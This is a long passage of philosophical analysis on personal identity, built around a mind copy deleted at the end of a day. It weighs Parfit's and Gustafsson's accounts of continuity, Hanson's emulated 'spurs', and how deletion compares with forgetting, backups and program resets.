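Gustafsson takes Parfit to hold that two long-lived branches do not have what matters in relation to each other, and he calls the difference in treatment between long and short branches "somewhat arbitrary". This would be a serious objection if Parfit had drawn a line at some number of days. But a relation that is worse than survival and better than death suggests a gradual decline, which doesn't need a sharp boundary.

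Parfit's reply needs a relation that weakens as the branch gets longer. One-way continuity from the traveller to the replica is absent whether the branch has lasted ten seconds or forty years. If chains of continuity may reverse direction, the two are continuous in both cases. So neither kind of continuity explains why a short branch is better than a long one.

The traveller's connectedness to the man who pressed the button declines over time. After ten minutes he has almost all of that man's memories, beliefs and plans, but after forty years he may have few of them. So on the most charitable reading, Parfit thinks a short branch is nearly as good as survival because nearly everything in the traveller's mind was there before the scan, and the replica has it too. On the invented figures used earlier, fewer than four in a hundred of the copy's memories, beliefs and traits at 16:59 date from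 after the split.

On this reading, clock time is a poor measure of how much the copy has to lose. If the technician ran the copy at a thousand times normal speed, it would live through about eleven months before 17:00. Even at normal speed, someone might hardly change during a week of routine work, then spend an hour on a decision that changes what they care about. A copy that has changed its mind about something important therefore has more to lose than we would estimate by counting its memories.

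Restricting Parfit's reply to branches that end soon raises a harder problem. His answer to Williams makes what matters depend only on the relation between the two people. Ten minutes after the scan, the traveller's relation to the replica's later life is the same whether the traveller's own heart will fail on Thursday or keep beating for forty years. If that relation contains almost everything that matters when he is about to die, it also does when he will live for decades. By the same reasoning, the original's relation at 9:10 on Monday to whatever future the copy has would contain almost everything that matters.

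Parfit could accept this and say that for a short while after any split, each mind has reason to be specially concerned about both futures, and that this concern fades as the two minds diverge. But this is hard to reconcile with his view that it makes a real difference which of the two will feel a future pain. If the original learns at 9:10 that the copy will be in pain at noon, it is hard to see why the original should dread that pain almost as if it were its own.

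*Fission, sameness, and survival*, a paper on the branch-line argument, claims that relation R also holds across branches, between the people who result from a duplication, and calls this "interbranch survival". If so, Parfit would have to accept that his notion of personal identity is circular, that relation R fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by survival, or that talk of persons branching has no clear meaning. He can deny that R holds across branches, because the one-way requirement rules it out. But he also claims that the traveller's relation to the replica, which does run across branches, contains almost everything that matters. He therefore needs a second relation nearly as valuable as R, and he does not say in Section 97 what it is.

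### Why the view is hard to believe

Parfit returned to the case in *A Response* (1987), his reply to a paper by Grant Gillett. He writes that a reductionist in the traveller's place should say that he has no reason to be concerned and that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, since he is connected to the replica by character, memory and the like. Parfit accepts reductionism but admits that he would find these claims hard to believe. He would find it far easier to think that what matters is that soon no one living will be him.

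Parfit's claim in the 1987 version is bolder than in the original. He does not mention that the replica lacks everything the traveller has thought since the scan, and he does not limit the claim to short branches. He also argues that if being destroyed and replicated is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. People fear that replication would lack some specially intimate relation to their future, and Parfit answers that this relation is always missing, even between today and tomorrow.

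He expects this to weaken what he calls direct concern, such as the dread of pain or death. It should not affect derivative concern, which people have for their future because of other things they care about, such as achieving an ambition or protecting those they love. He reports that convincing himself of the arguments again always stuns his direct concern for a while, but that his old belief returns when he forgets them.

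The reversal would give the copy some comfort if a person's relation to themselves tomorrow were no closer than their relation to a replica. That is plausible for a replica made this minute, but the original is like a replica made at 9:00. Someone who goes to bed tonight will normally wake up with today's conversations and resolutions, whereas the original will wake up without those the copy has had since 9:00. So even if ordinary survival is worth less than people suppose, it includes something that the copy lacks.

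In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit is more precise about where belief becomes difficult. Before he presses the button, he can look forward down the main line to forty years of life, but after he has pressed it and talked to his replica, he can't look forward in the same way. He has to direct his concern back up the branch line, past the point of division, and then forward down the main line. Parfit says that this would be difficult, but that the difficulty is not surprising and so is not a sufficient argument against his view.

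Whether this difficulty counts against Parfit depends on its cause. A lingering belief in some further fact would make replication frightening both before and after the traveller presses the button, so it cannot easily explain why the view becomes harder to believe afterwards. Talking to the replica might explain the change, because it makes vivid that the replica is another person. But the continuity between them has changed too. Before the scan, the replica was going to continue everything in the traveller's mind, and now it will not continue all of it. Parfit recommends tracing continuity back to the division and then forward to the replica, but he rules this out when he says that continuity must run in one direction.

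## Whether a shared past with the original is enough

Tracing concern back to the split and then forward along the original's life relies on unordered continuity, or R*, whose chains may change direction. Parfit and Lewis excluded such chains, but other reductionists need not. If R* is what matters in survival, the copy at 16:59 stands in the relation that matters to the original on Tuesday and at every later time in the original's life. The copy could then be calm about its deletion for much the same reason as the mind at 8:55 could.

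### The case for unordered continuity

R* descends from Paul Grice's 1941 analysis of personal identity. Grice starts from total temporary states, each consisting of all the experiences one person has at a given time. Perry (1972) restates the analysis using a single link. One state is linked to another if the second would, under certain conditions, contain a memory of an experience in the first. Two states belong to the same person if and only if both are in a set closed under this link, taken in either direction. To build such a set, we start with one state, add every state linked to it in either direction, and repeat this for each new member until there is nothing left to add.

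Suppose we start with the copy's state at 16:59. The copy remembers breakfast on Sunday, so the state it was in at that breakfast joins the set. On Tuesday the original remembers the same breakfast, so its Tuesday state joins too. On Grice's analysis, the copy and the original are therefore one person.

Philosophers allow both directions because people forget parts of their lives. Someone may forget one period entirely but remember what came before it, and most of us would say that the same person lived through both. In *Non-branching personal persistence*, Gustafsson (2018) reports that Brueckner later argued for unordered continuity for this reason. Huiyuhl Yi has also based analyses of identity on unordered continuity, although the ones he prefers require a one-way chain as well. Brueckner and Yi both considered extra conditions to stop two simultaneous people from counting as one. Saying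 that R* by itself justifies special concern is a further step, but according to Gustafsson, some defenders of psychological continuity also leave out the one-way requirement when they explain special concern.

This step has some appeal. Ordered continuity connects even people who have little in common. After sixty years, the original may have forgotten nearly everything the mind at 9:00 knew and given up all its plans, yet a one-way chain still runs between them. The copy at 16:59 and the original on Tuesday, by contrast, agree about almost everything. If a long chain can give the mind at 9:00 a reason to care about someone so different, it seems odd that two very strong links should give the copy no such reason just because one of them runs backward.

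The usual answer is that each stage in a one-way chain passes something on to the next. But after sixty years, there may be nothing left of what the mind at 9:00 passed on, and it is not obvious why having passed something on should matter if none of it remains. Parfit could partly concede this, because he thinks connectedness matters more than continuity. On his view, the mind at 9:00 has less reason to care about those distant years than about Tuesday. That would not improve the copy's position, since the copy is not even continuous with the original in his sense.

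### Interbranch survival

In *Fission, sameness, and survival*, Johanna Seibt argues that Parfit's own specifications commit him to interbranch survival, meaning that relation R holds across branches as well as along them. In *Psychological Continuity, Fission, and the Non-Branching Constraint*, Francescotti (2008) also assumes that the two people who wake up in My Division are R-related to each other.

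If A is the same person as B, then B is the same person as A, so it is natural to treat continuity as symmetric too. The copy is then continuous with the mind at 9:00, which is continuous with the original. If continuity is also transitive, the copy is continuous with the original.

Seibt derives her trilemma about circularity, ordinary survival and branching from this result. It arises if we suppose that R does hold across branches. Gustafsson shows that once chains may reverse, every stage of both people in a division is related to every other stage. The relations no longer form a tree, so nothing in them separates one branch from another, and talk of branches is empty. A reductionist could restore the branches by adding that the copy and the original are different people, but that would be circular, because the criterion of identity was supposed to tell us who is who. Or the reductionist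 could leave R as it is and say that the copy at 10:00 survives as the original at 10:00, which is not what anyone ordinarily means by survival.

The short argument fails at its last step under Parfit's one-way requirement, because continuity can be symmetric without being transitive through a chain that changes direction. Two cousins are each in direct line with their grandmother, and she with them, but the cousins are not in direct line with each other. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit says that both people who result from a division can call the original person "my past self", and that they can share a past self without being the same self as each other.

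The requirement also lets us define a branch without mentioning persons, which avoids circularity. In Gustafsson's proposal, which refines Brueckner's condition, the continuity between two stages has branched if it includes a pair of stages such that some further stage is continuous with one of the pair but not the other. On Monday, the copy at 10:00 and the original at 10:00 are on different branches because the copy at 16:59 is continuous with the 10:00 copy but not with the 10:00 original.

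The trilemma is therefore a problem for anyone who uses one relation to tell the copy and the original apart when counting people, and then relies on the same relation to connect them when consoling the copy. It does not refute relation R as Parfit explained it in his footnotes and replies. Seibt thinks that Parfit's branch-line argument keeps its larger significance because it can show that sameness is distinct from numerical identity, even though it fails to show that survival is.

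### My Long Division

Gustafsson objects to R* itself, using a longer version of My Division in which both Lefty and Righty live on for many years. Lefty is connected to Wholly, the person-stage before the operation, and Wholly is connected to Righty and Old Righty. If R* is what matters, Lefty has reason for special concern about Righty, who is a different person in a different bed at the same time, and about all of Righty's old age. Gustafsson finds it implausible that Lefty has any such reason.

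Suppose Lefty has spare money and can pay it into his own pension or Righty's. He may have moral reasons to be generous. But if R* is what matters, paying into Righty's pension would be just as prudent as paying into his own, even if the two had not spoken for thirty years.

A defender of R* could accept that Lefty has a prudential reason to fund Righty's retirement. Reductionists already ask people to give up firm convictions about their own futures, and one more may not seem too much. But the case for relation R rests on similar convictions. My Division is persuasive because most people agree that a patient who would welcome one successful transplant should not dread two. A reductionist who relies on that judgement cannot easily dismiss the equally firm judgement that Lefty has no such reason.

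Gustafsson considers whether a restriction on causes could save R*. It would have to exclude the chain from Lefty to Old Righty while keeping the chains that connect people across periods they have forgotten. He shows that no one who agrees with Parfit about Wholly can consistently adopt such a restriction. Either transplant alone would have preserved what matters, so Wholly has reason to care about both Lefty and Old Righty. Wholly's links to Lefty and to Old Righty must then both have the right kind of cause, and the chain from Lefty to Old Righty consists of just those two links.

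A non-branching condition would exclude Lefty's concern for Old Righty, but Gustafsson calls such a condition ad hoc in an account of what matters. Identity needs one because nobody can be identical to two people, but special concern has no such limit, and Wholly seems to have reason for it in both directions. The condition wouldn't help the copy either, because the copy's chain to the original also runs through a split. Whatever rules out Lefty's concern for Old Righty is therefore likely to rule out the copy's concern for the original.

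There is also a positive reason for the one-way rule in *Fission and the Fear of Death* (2026), a conference abstract. It uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would reliably change the second. The abstract proposes that a person survives if someone in the future depends strongly enough on that person's present state, through a chain that runs only forward in time. Changing one of the traveller's memories just before the scan would change the replica, but changing it just after the scan would not. By this criterion, the replica continues the traveller as he was just before the scan, but not the original who remains after it.

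The copy's chain fails the same test. For a change in the copy at 16:59 to reach the original on Tuesday along that chain, it would first have to change the mind at 9:00, and nothing that happens in the afternoon can change the mind as it was that morning. So backward and forward links differ in more than the direction in which we draw them.

This does not prove that special concern must follow causes. *Fission and the Fear of Death* supports that claim by appealing to an existential fear, which it traces to the loss of the "thisness" of subjective experience. A reductionist who believes in no further fact will want to know what thisness is. The abstract also attributes to Parfit the view that the replica stands in relation R to the traveller after the scan, but Parfit's one-way requirement rules this out.

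### Deleting the original, restarting a backup and sharing a pain

R* is symmetric, so any consolation it offers the copy is also available to the original. Suppose the technician decides at 16:55 to delete the original instead. If R* is what matters, the original should take the news as calmly as the copy did.

Many people would accept this at 9:01, when the two minds have barely begun to differ and a coin toss would be a fair way to choose between them. But R* does not come in degrees, so the verdict is the same after ten years. Suppose the technician leaves both minds running for a decade, during which the original makes new friends and changes profession while the copy goes on with routine work. Each is still R*-related to the other's whole future. For their friends' sake, they might care which of them the technician deletes, but neither would have any reason of special concern to mind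 being the one deleted.

The copy can test its reasoning by asking whether it would expect the original to accept deletion on the same terms. If it would not, and it does not think the original's hardware makes the difference, then the shared past cannot be what consoles it.

Backups make the problem worse. Suppose the technician saved the mind's state twenty years ago and has never run the file. On Monday evening they delete both the copy and the original, and on Tuesday they restart the mind from the backup. A chain runs from the copy at 16:59 back through twenty years to the saved state, then forward to the restarted mind. If R* is what matters, the copy has what matters in that mind, even though the restarted mind knows nothing of anyone the copy met in the last twenty years. This holds however old the file is and however long it stays in storage, as long as somebody eventually restarts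 it.

Gustafsson describes a case with the same structure, called My Asynchronous Replication. A scanner on Earth destroys a man's body and sends the record to the Moon and to Mars. The machine on the Moon builds a replica, who dies before the machine on Mars builds another. The two replicas are connected only through the man on Earth. One might think that the replica on the Moon has little to fear if he lives for just an hour. But the chain connecting him to the replica on Mars is no weaker if he lives for fifty years, so R* implies that his death would be no worse than an ordinary night's sleep even then.

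Ordered continuity also has a difficulty with backups, though a less serious one. Yi (2013), in *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity*, examines divisions in which one offshoot appears later than the other. Suppose that someone scans a woman at thirty, and a machine builds a replica from the scan when she is sixty. On Gustafsson's criterion of identity, the continuity has branched, so the woman at thirty is not the same person as the woman at fifty. Yi objects to such results on the grounds that a mere scan should not be able to end a person. Gustafsson replies that the scan does so only in combination with the later replica. A reductionist can accept this result because it concerns only identity. A one-way chain still runs from the woman at thirty to the woman at fifty, so she has lost nothing that matters.

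R* has more extreme consequences in a species that reproduces by dividing, like the one Parfit imagines. He says that the first of these beings is as psychologically distant from a remote descendant as Parfit himself is from his great-great-grandson. Two such descendants on different branches could share only what every member of the species shares. R* would still connect them, as it would any other two members alive.

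Pain raises a further difficulty. Suppose both minds learn at 10:00 that one of them will be in severe pain at noon. The copy at 10:00 is R*-related to both the copy and the original at noon, and neither relation is closer under R*. The copy should therefore dread the pain equally whichever of them will feel it. Given the choice, it should accept an hour of pain to spare the original sixty-one minutes, out of prudence rather than kindness.

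One of Francescotti's examples could make this seem less strange. He imagines an ordinary brain in which each half could support a person if surgeons transplanted it. He assumes the two halves are R-related to each other, as the two people in My Division are, yet we would say there is only one person. He concludes that the only reason to treat the cases differently is that the halves of an ordinary brain share a body, which is not a psychological condition. If so, a reductionist who cares only about psychology might have to accept that the copy and the original share their concerns as the two halves of a brain do.

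But the cases differ psychologically. In an ordinary brain the halves constantly communicate, so what one half registers soon affects the other. After 9:00 nothing the original feels affects the copy. If the technician connected the two minds so that each had immediate access to the other's experiences, it would be much more plausible that the copy should dread the original's pain, but the reason would be that connection rather than their shared past.

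### A link that weakens along the chain

Several of these results are hard to accept because R* is all-or-nothing. An obvious fix is to let it hold by degrees. Parfit proposed something similar for connectedness in *Personal Identity*, where he says that memories fade, ambitions give way to new ones, and characters gradually change. On this view, a person could speak of "my most recent self", of a distant self, or of someone who is hardly a past self at all.

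Suppose each link has a strength between 0 and 1. A route's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, and the strongest route between two stages determines how much special concern one stage has reason to have for the other. The figures here are invented.

| From | To | Route | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, 16:59 on Monday | Original, Tuesday | Back to 9:00, then forward | 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 |
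| Copy, 16:59 on Monday | Original, ten years later | Back to 9:00, then forward | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |
| Copy, 16:59 on Monday | Restarted twenty-year-old backup | Back to 9:00, back twenty years, then forward | 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27 |
| Copy, if it runs for forty years | Original, after the same forty years | Back to 9:00, then forward | 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 |

An ordinary night's sleep might have a strength of 0.95, so the copy's 0.90 is not far below normal survival. This would explain why the end of a short branch seems so much less serious than the end of a long one, and why a coin toss seems fair at 9:01 but not after ten years. The restarted backup would be a poor substitute but better than nothing, which is roughly how one would regard a person who had lost all memory of the last twenty years. Distant relatives in Parfit's dividing species would have almost no reason for special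 concern about one another.

The reason for multiplying the strengths is less clear. We could instead say that a route is only as strong as its weakest link, which would give 0.95 for the original on Tuesday and 0.30 for the backup. The best argument for multiplying is that the product estimates how many earlier mental states two minds still share. If the copy and the original have each kept 95 of every hundred mental states that the mind had at 9:00, and their losses are independent, they still share about 90 of them.

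This number leaves out everything the copy has added. A copy that ran at high speed could triple its memories before 17:00 without forgetting anything from before the split, and its link to the mind at 9:00 would still be 1. We could instead measure the link as the share of the copy's present mind that was already there at 9:00, which would be about a third. The second measure seems closer to what the copy stands to lose, but the idea that links weaken along a chain gives no reason to prefer either measure.

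The repair also does worst immediately after the split. At 9:01 each link might have a strength of 0.99, which gives about 0.98 for the copy's relation to the original. Suppose that both minds will run for years, and that the link between the copy now and the copy in a year has a strength of 0.80. The copy would then have more reason to dread a pain that the original is about to feel than an equal pain that it will feel itself next year. A link that weakens with time does not answer Gustafsson's objection to R*, because the objection applies to Lefty and Righty as soon as they wake up, when they are most alike.

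One could add a penalty for each change of direction in a route. If each turn halves the route's strength, the copy's relation to Tuesday's original falls to about 0.45. If each turn multiplies the strength by 0, no relation is left, and the result is the same as under ordered continuity. The reason for a penalty is that none of the copy's thoughts since 9:00 get past the turn. If that is a good reason, it supports a factor of 0 rather than one half.

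A defender of a milder penalty would have to say that the copy should care less about whether anyone continues its own thinking and more about how much of a mind like its own will exist in the future. That is an intelligible concern, and the original would mostly satisfy it. But the shared past would then matter only because it made the two minds alike, and a mind that resembled the copy for some other reason would do just as well.

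## Whether being deleted is like forgetting a day

The copy may be able to stay calm about being deleted without a theory of chains. People forget parts of their lives without thinking that anyone has died, and the copy could likewise regard its eight hours as time that the original won't remember. The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects short-lived copies to think this way.

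### Hanson's spurs

Hanson's book describes an economy that runs on brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with that person's mental habits. Most ems are temporary copies. Hanson calls a copy a spur if it starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by the close of it. Spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour as the spur experiences it. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the worker who made the spur learns nothing from the task. According to the book, ems see the end of a spur "as a part of them they choose not to remember" rather than as death.

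Hanson told the interviewer Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that doing a task and learning from it have always happened together. Ems could separate the two, and would pay to remember only what was worth the cost. A spur might report what happened, or leave a record, but the original wouldn't feel that it had been there. Hanson also said that many people in his audiences are indignant when they hear that a spur's life ends in erasure, but that much of the objection goes away if he says the spur will retire to a slower speed and keep living.

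These are one speaker's impressions of his audiences, but they count against the comparison with forgetting, because people apparently minded that the spur would end. The original doesn't remember the spur's day in either version, so if people had thought of erasure as forgetting, slow retirement should have made little difference to them.

Hanson's claim is a forecast of what ems will think. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* explains why it could come true even if the attitude is mistaken. At least some ems would be relaxed about deletion, and they would be the ones who volunteered for short tasks that end in it. The review refers doubtful readers to Hanson's essay *Is Forgotten Party Death?*, but adds that whether the attitude is right is "almost irrelevant". That may be true for someone forecasting the labour market, but whether the attitude is right is what matters to the copy. If the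 attitude spreads because employers find it convenient, its popularity is not evidence that it is right or wrong.

Hanson says that he leaves aside questions such as "Is it me?" and asks only what kind of society ems would form. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objects that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind", because the whole book assumes that ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan doesn't discuss spurs, but one could make a similar objection there, since describing a spur as a part that the em chooses not to remember already treats the spur and the surviving em as one person. A reader reviewing the book on Hardcover (*The Age of Em*, 2016) doubts the forecast itself and expects ems to disagree widely about spurs and death.

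### The same pattern of memories

Even so, the comparison is more than a convenient attitude, because forgetting can have the same structure as the copy's situation. Gustafsson discusses the Senile General, a case Paul Grice adapted from an eighteenth-century example by Thomas Reid. A young officer captures a flag, and at the time he remembers being flogged as a boy. As an old general, he still remembers the flogging but has forgotten capturing the flag and everything after it.

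Suppose for now that memories are the only psychological connections that count. The officer and the general both remember the boy's experiences, but the general remembers none of the officer's. Parfit's Sleeping Pill has the same structure within a single night, as do My Long Division and the Monday case.

| Case | Earlier stage | Stage the survivor doesn't remember | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
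| Senile General | The boy | The officer | The general |
| Sleeping Pill | The person before taking the pill | The person almost an hour later | The person who wakes up |
| My Long Division | Wholly | Lefty | Old Righty |
| Monday | The mind at 9:00 | The copy at 16:59 | The original on Tuesday |

Most people would say the officer has reason to be especially concerned about the general. It would be imprudent of him to gamble away his pension, even though the general won't remember the gambling. The copy can argue that its memories connect it to the original on Tuesday in the same way that the officer's memories connect him to the general. If psychological connections are all that matters, the copy has the same kind of reason to care about Tuesday, and it can look forward to the original's life as the officer looks forward to retirement.

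### The poison and the sleeping pill

A believer in ordered continuity has to reject this argument, because no one-way chain of memories runs from the officer to the general. Gustafsson shows how hard that is to accept by comparing two pieces of news. Someone swallowed a pill nearly an hour ago and is about to fall asleep. In the first scenario, they learn that the pill was poison and they will never wake. In the second, they learn that it was one of Parfit's sleeping pills, so they will wake as usual but remember nothing of the past half-hour.

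If one-way chains of memory are what matters in survival, learning that they will be deleted is as bad for someone as learning that they will forget the day. In both cases, no person-stage after they fall asleep will continue them as they are now. Yet the news of deletion is terrible, while the news of forgetting a day is trivial.

A defender could say that part of the difference has nothing to do with survival, since the poison also leaves children without a parent and work unfinished. But someone who had no children and whose work was done would still dread the poison much more. And if a painful operation were scheduled for ten the next morning, someone who had taken the sleeping pill would still have reason to dread it. It would be odd to tell them not to worry because they would have forgotten this conversation by then.

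If the technician deletes both minds at 17:00 on Monday, the copy is like the person who took the poison. If the technician deletes only the copy, somebody will remember everything up to 9:00, just as the person who took the sleeping pill will remember everything up to the last half-hour. Under ordered continuity, the copy has no future in either case. If that view is wrong about the sleeping pill, it may also be wrong about the case where only the copy is deleted.

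### The Sufficient-Success Argument

Gustafsson agrees that the sleeping pill is harmless, but he doesn't think that this can console someone in the copy's position. His Sufficient-Success Argument sets the officer beside Lefty. It has four premises:

1. The officer has at least some reason for special concern about the general.
2. Lefty has no reason for special concern about Old Righty.
3. Lefty and Old Righty are at least as well connected psychologically as the officer and the general. In each pair, one link leads back to an earlier stage and another leads forward from it. My Long Division has these links and several more, such as the one from Righty to Old Righty.
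4. If psychological continuity is what matters, then connections that are enough to justify special concern in one case are enough in any other case where they hold.

Suppose that psychological continuity is what matters. The first premise then implies that the officer's connections to the general are enough. The third and fourth imply that Lefty's connections to Old Righty are enough too, which contradicts the second. Gustafsson concludes that psychological continuity can't be what matters, at least if it consists only of psychological connections and their causal relations and doesn't require that a brain continues to exist.

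The copy and Gustafsson use the same comparison, and both accept that forgetting is harmless, but they draw opposite conclusions. The copy assumes that only psychology matters and infers that its deletion is harmless too. Gustafsson adds the premise that Lefty has no stake in Righty's old age, and infers that something besides psychology must make forgetting harmless. Lefty's having no such stake seems more certain than the claim that only psychology matters, and a reader who is undecided about the copy can still have a firm view about Lefty.

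Someone could also reject the first premise by claiming that nobody has reason for special concern about their own future. Parfit calls this the Extreme Claim and thinks it defensible. As Gustafsson points out, the claim doesn't support the view that psychological continuity matters in survival, because it implies that nothing does. Deletion would then deprive the copy of nothing that other people have, and the comparison with forgetting would be unnecessary.

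### What gets through the night

So far only memories have counted as connections. But the general probably still has many of the officer's beliefs and desires, and the person who wakes up after taking the sleeping pill has nearly all the beliefs and desires they had the evening before. If these count as connections too, a one-way link runs directly from the evening to the morning, and under ordered continuity, taking the pill is no longer like taking the poison.

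Forgetting is then a small loss of the same kind as death. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone near the end of the forgotten half-hour has 4,000 memories, beliefs and traits from before it and twenty acquired during it. The sleeping pill erases only the twenty, while the poison erases all 4,020. This fits how people feel about the two pills. It also allows for some regret about taking the sleeping pill, for instance if one of the twenty was the solution to a problem.

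The original shares nearly all the copy's older beliefs, but didn't get them through the copy. This makes the copy's case different from that of someone who takes the pill, whose older beliefs have to survive the forgotten half-hour to reach the morning. If a blow to the head during that half-hour destroys their knowledge of French, they won't speak French in the morning, because the pill removes the memory of the half-hour without undoing its damage. But a fault that destroyed the copy's French at 14:00 on Monday would leave the original's intact.

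A reductionist can therefore distinguish forgetting from deletion on psychological grounds. People who forget an evening lose only the newest part of the mind they had then, and most of it carries on. When the technician deletes the copy, none of its mind carries on, although the original has its own version of the older part.

The philosopher Andrew Brennan argued in *Amnesia and Psychological Continuity* (1985) that even a forgotten episode can be psychologically connected to what follows. As Gustafsson reports the case, an infection inside Pamela's skull stops her from forming memories for a time. When she wakes, her psychological states still depend causally on her psychology during the episode.

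Gustafsson answers that the infection, rather than Pamela's thoughts during the episode, caused the gap in her memory. To find a causal link from those thoughts to her later ones, we might have to count the overall working of her brain as part of her psychological state. The theory would then be hard to distinguish from one that requires the same brain. He adds that such links could be trivial, since she remembers nothing of the episode, and says Brennan was aware of this problem.

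This seems right about the gap itself, but a forgotten experience can still affect a person in other ways. A quarrel may leave someone irritable the next morning, and an hour's practice may leave them slightly better at the piano. Such effects are too slight to amount to strong connectedness, but they depend on what the person thought and did during the forgotten time. The copy's afternoon has no such effects on the original. If the copy quarrels with someone at 16:00, the quarrel won't change the original's mood.

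Amnesia can also be temporary, which is a problem for the view that only what a person can recall at the time matters. Suppose the sleeping pill blocks the memory of the last half-hour only until noon the next day. On this view, the person about to fall asleep has reason to dread a pain at one in the afternoon but not an equal pain at eight in the morning. That can't be right, since the same person wakes up before either pain. The obvious remedy is to count memories that the brain still stores, even if the person can't yet retrieve them.

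This remedy can't help the copy unless someone keeps a record of its mind, and in the Monday case as described, the technician keeps none. Hanson thinks that ems could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If the technician archived the copy at 16:59 and wrote its afternoon into the original's memory on Friday, the copy's position would be something like that of a person with temporary amnesia.

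### If a continuous brain makes forgetting harmless

Gustafsson doesn't think beliefs and desires alone solve the problem, because Lefty's persuasive paper could still give him a stake in Old Righty's future. He considers five versions of the view that psychological continuity is what matters. The last column applies each version to Monday.

| Version | Should the officer be concerned about the general? | Should Lefty be concerned about Old Righty? | Should the copy be concerned about the original? |
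|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered continuity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unordered continuity that must not branch | Yes | No | No |
| Ordered continuity, memories only | No | No | No |
| Ordered continuity with beliefs and desires, any cause | Yes | Only if Lefty influences him enough | Only if the copy influences it enough |
| Ordered continuity with beliefs and desires, through a continuous brain | Yes | No | No |

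Gustafsson wants a version with a yes in the first column of answers and a no in the second. Two versions qualify, but he rejects the ban on branching as ad hoc. That leaves the last version, which isn't purely psychological. The copy gains little from any version. The only one that gives it an unconditional reason to be concerned about the original also gives Lefty the same kind of reason to be concerned about Old Righty.

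If forgetting is harmless because the same brain continues, Hanson's comparison fails for the deleted copy. The person who wakes up after taking the sleeping pill has the same brain as the night before, but the original on Tuesday runs on a machine that never ran the copy, assuming the technician used a separate one.

It isn't clear why a continuous brain should matter so much. Gustafsson says that anyone who requires the normal cause needs to explain why continuity justifies special concern only when it has that cause. He himself favours phenomenal continuity over continuity of the brain. Phenomenal continuity holds between experiences that someone has together in one conscious state, and it extends through time by a chain of such states. He doesn't count it as a psychological connection in his argument, and he has argued elsewhere that it can survive dreamless sleep.

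Phenomenal continuity could explain the difference between the two pills. The stream of consciousness during the forgotten half-hour would resume in the morning, whereas after the poison it would not. But phenomenal continuity wouldn't connect the copy to the original. After 9:00 no experience in one mind is had together with an experience in the other, and the copy's stream stops at 17:00.

Reductionists who think that neither brains nor streams of consciousness matter in themselves can still distinguish the copy's deletion from an ordinary person's forgetting by the route through which old beliefs reach the survivor. This distinction is harder to apply when the one who forgets is also software.

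### Resetting a program

Suppose there is only one program. The technician saves its state at 9:00 on Monday, lets it work until 17:00, and then restores the saved state. On Tuesday the program has all its memories from before the save and none from the rest of Monday. Hardcover's reviewer wonders whether reverting oneself to a backup would be suicide. Many people would probably call it losing a day.

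However, the reset resembles the copy's deletion when judged by the test of the lost French. If a fault destroys the program's French at 14:00, the reset restores it from the backup. Nothing in the program's mind at 16:59, old or new, carries over to Tuesday. The program at 16:59 is related to the restored program as the copy is to the original.

Suppose the technician instead removes everything the program has acquired since 9:00 and leaves the rest in place. If nothing older has changed during the day, the result is bit-for-bit identical to the reset, but the old beliefs stay where they were, as they do in a person who takes the sleeping pill. It is hard to believe that the program should dread the reset but be calm about this method. The two may not even be separate methods, because a backup tool could save time by overwriting only the data that has changed since the backup. A reductionist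 like Parfit, who thinks that the effect matters and its cause does not, should say that they are equally good or equally bad.

If both are as harmless as the sleeping pill, the copy has a much better argument than before. The first steps come from a commenter who writes as AgentME. If the copy merged with the original at the end of its task, and the merged mind had the memories of both, the copy would have no reason to fear death. AgentME then adds a step before the merger, in which somebody resets the copy's memory to the moment of the scan, and compares this to getting blackout drunk. But the copy would then bring nothing to the merger that the original didn't already have, so it seems to make no difference if the technician skips the merger and deletes the copy.

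Winding back the copy's memory is a bigger step than it seems, because it leaves nobody who will remember the copy's afternoon or can carry out its resolutions, as somebody could in the first version. The merger then only makes it look as if the copy were still taking part. But anyone who objects to this step has to say that winding back a mind's memory is already as bad as the deletion, and they would have to say the same about the reset. Someone who would happily reset themselves to be rid of a bad day can't consistently regard the copy's deletion as a catastrophe, unless the two differ in some other way.

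One remaining difference is that the original runs during the copy's day, but freezing the original until 17:00 would leave the copy no better off. The cases also differ in hardware, since the restored program runs on the same machine as the program that was running at 16:59.

Running on the same hardware seems neither necessary nor sufficient for what matters. Data centres can already move a running program between machines with hardly any interruption, and Hanson's ems can change their speed by changing hardware. If the same hardware were necessary, a mind would lose what matters in every such move, even though it kept all its memories and continued its train of thought. Suppose instead that the original and the copy share one machine from 9:00, with the processor switching between them many times a second. The same hardware then runs the copy on Monday and the original on Tuesday, yet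 the copy is hardly better off at 16:59 than if it had been running on a machine in the next room.

One could reply that a brain may correspond to the running process and the region of memory that holds its state, rather than to the whole machine. The copy and the original have different processes even on a shared machine, which would explain why sharing one doesn't help the copy. But a full reset stops the process and overwrites its memory, so the program at 16:59 would lose this kind of continuity too. Anyone who would be calm about a reset at 17:00 therefore has no good physical reason to be less calm about the technician deleting a copy.

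## The view from before the split, and other ways of counting persons

Someone who says they would happily reset themselves at 17:00 is probably imagining the decision as it looks in the morning. At 8:55 on Monday, the mind can agree to the copying and the deletion and still have a future, because the original will continue it for many years. At 16:59, the copy has nobody to continue it. If ordered continuity is what matters, the mind can be right to agree calmly and the copy right to object, even though the copy remembers agreeing.

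### From 8:55 to 16:59

Suppose both minds wake at 9:00 in identical virtual rooms, each with a sealed envelope containing the word "original" or "copy". The mind at 8:55 already knew that the technician would delete one of them at 17:00 and keep the other running. When the copy opens its envelope, it learns nothing new about what will happen, only which of the two it is. That is very bad news for the copy, although there was no corresponding bad news for the mind at 8:55.

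This is a little like a lottery, but much easier to agree to. If ten people draw lots for nine places in a lifeboat, each risks drowning and has reason to be afraid before the draw. On Parfit's view, the mind at 8:55 runs no such risk, because it is certain to have a continuer with a long life. The copy that stands to lose everything on Monday evening doesn't exist until 9:00. So the mind's easy agreement is poor evidence that the copy has little to lose.

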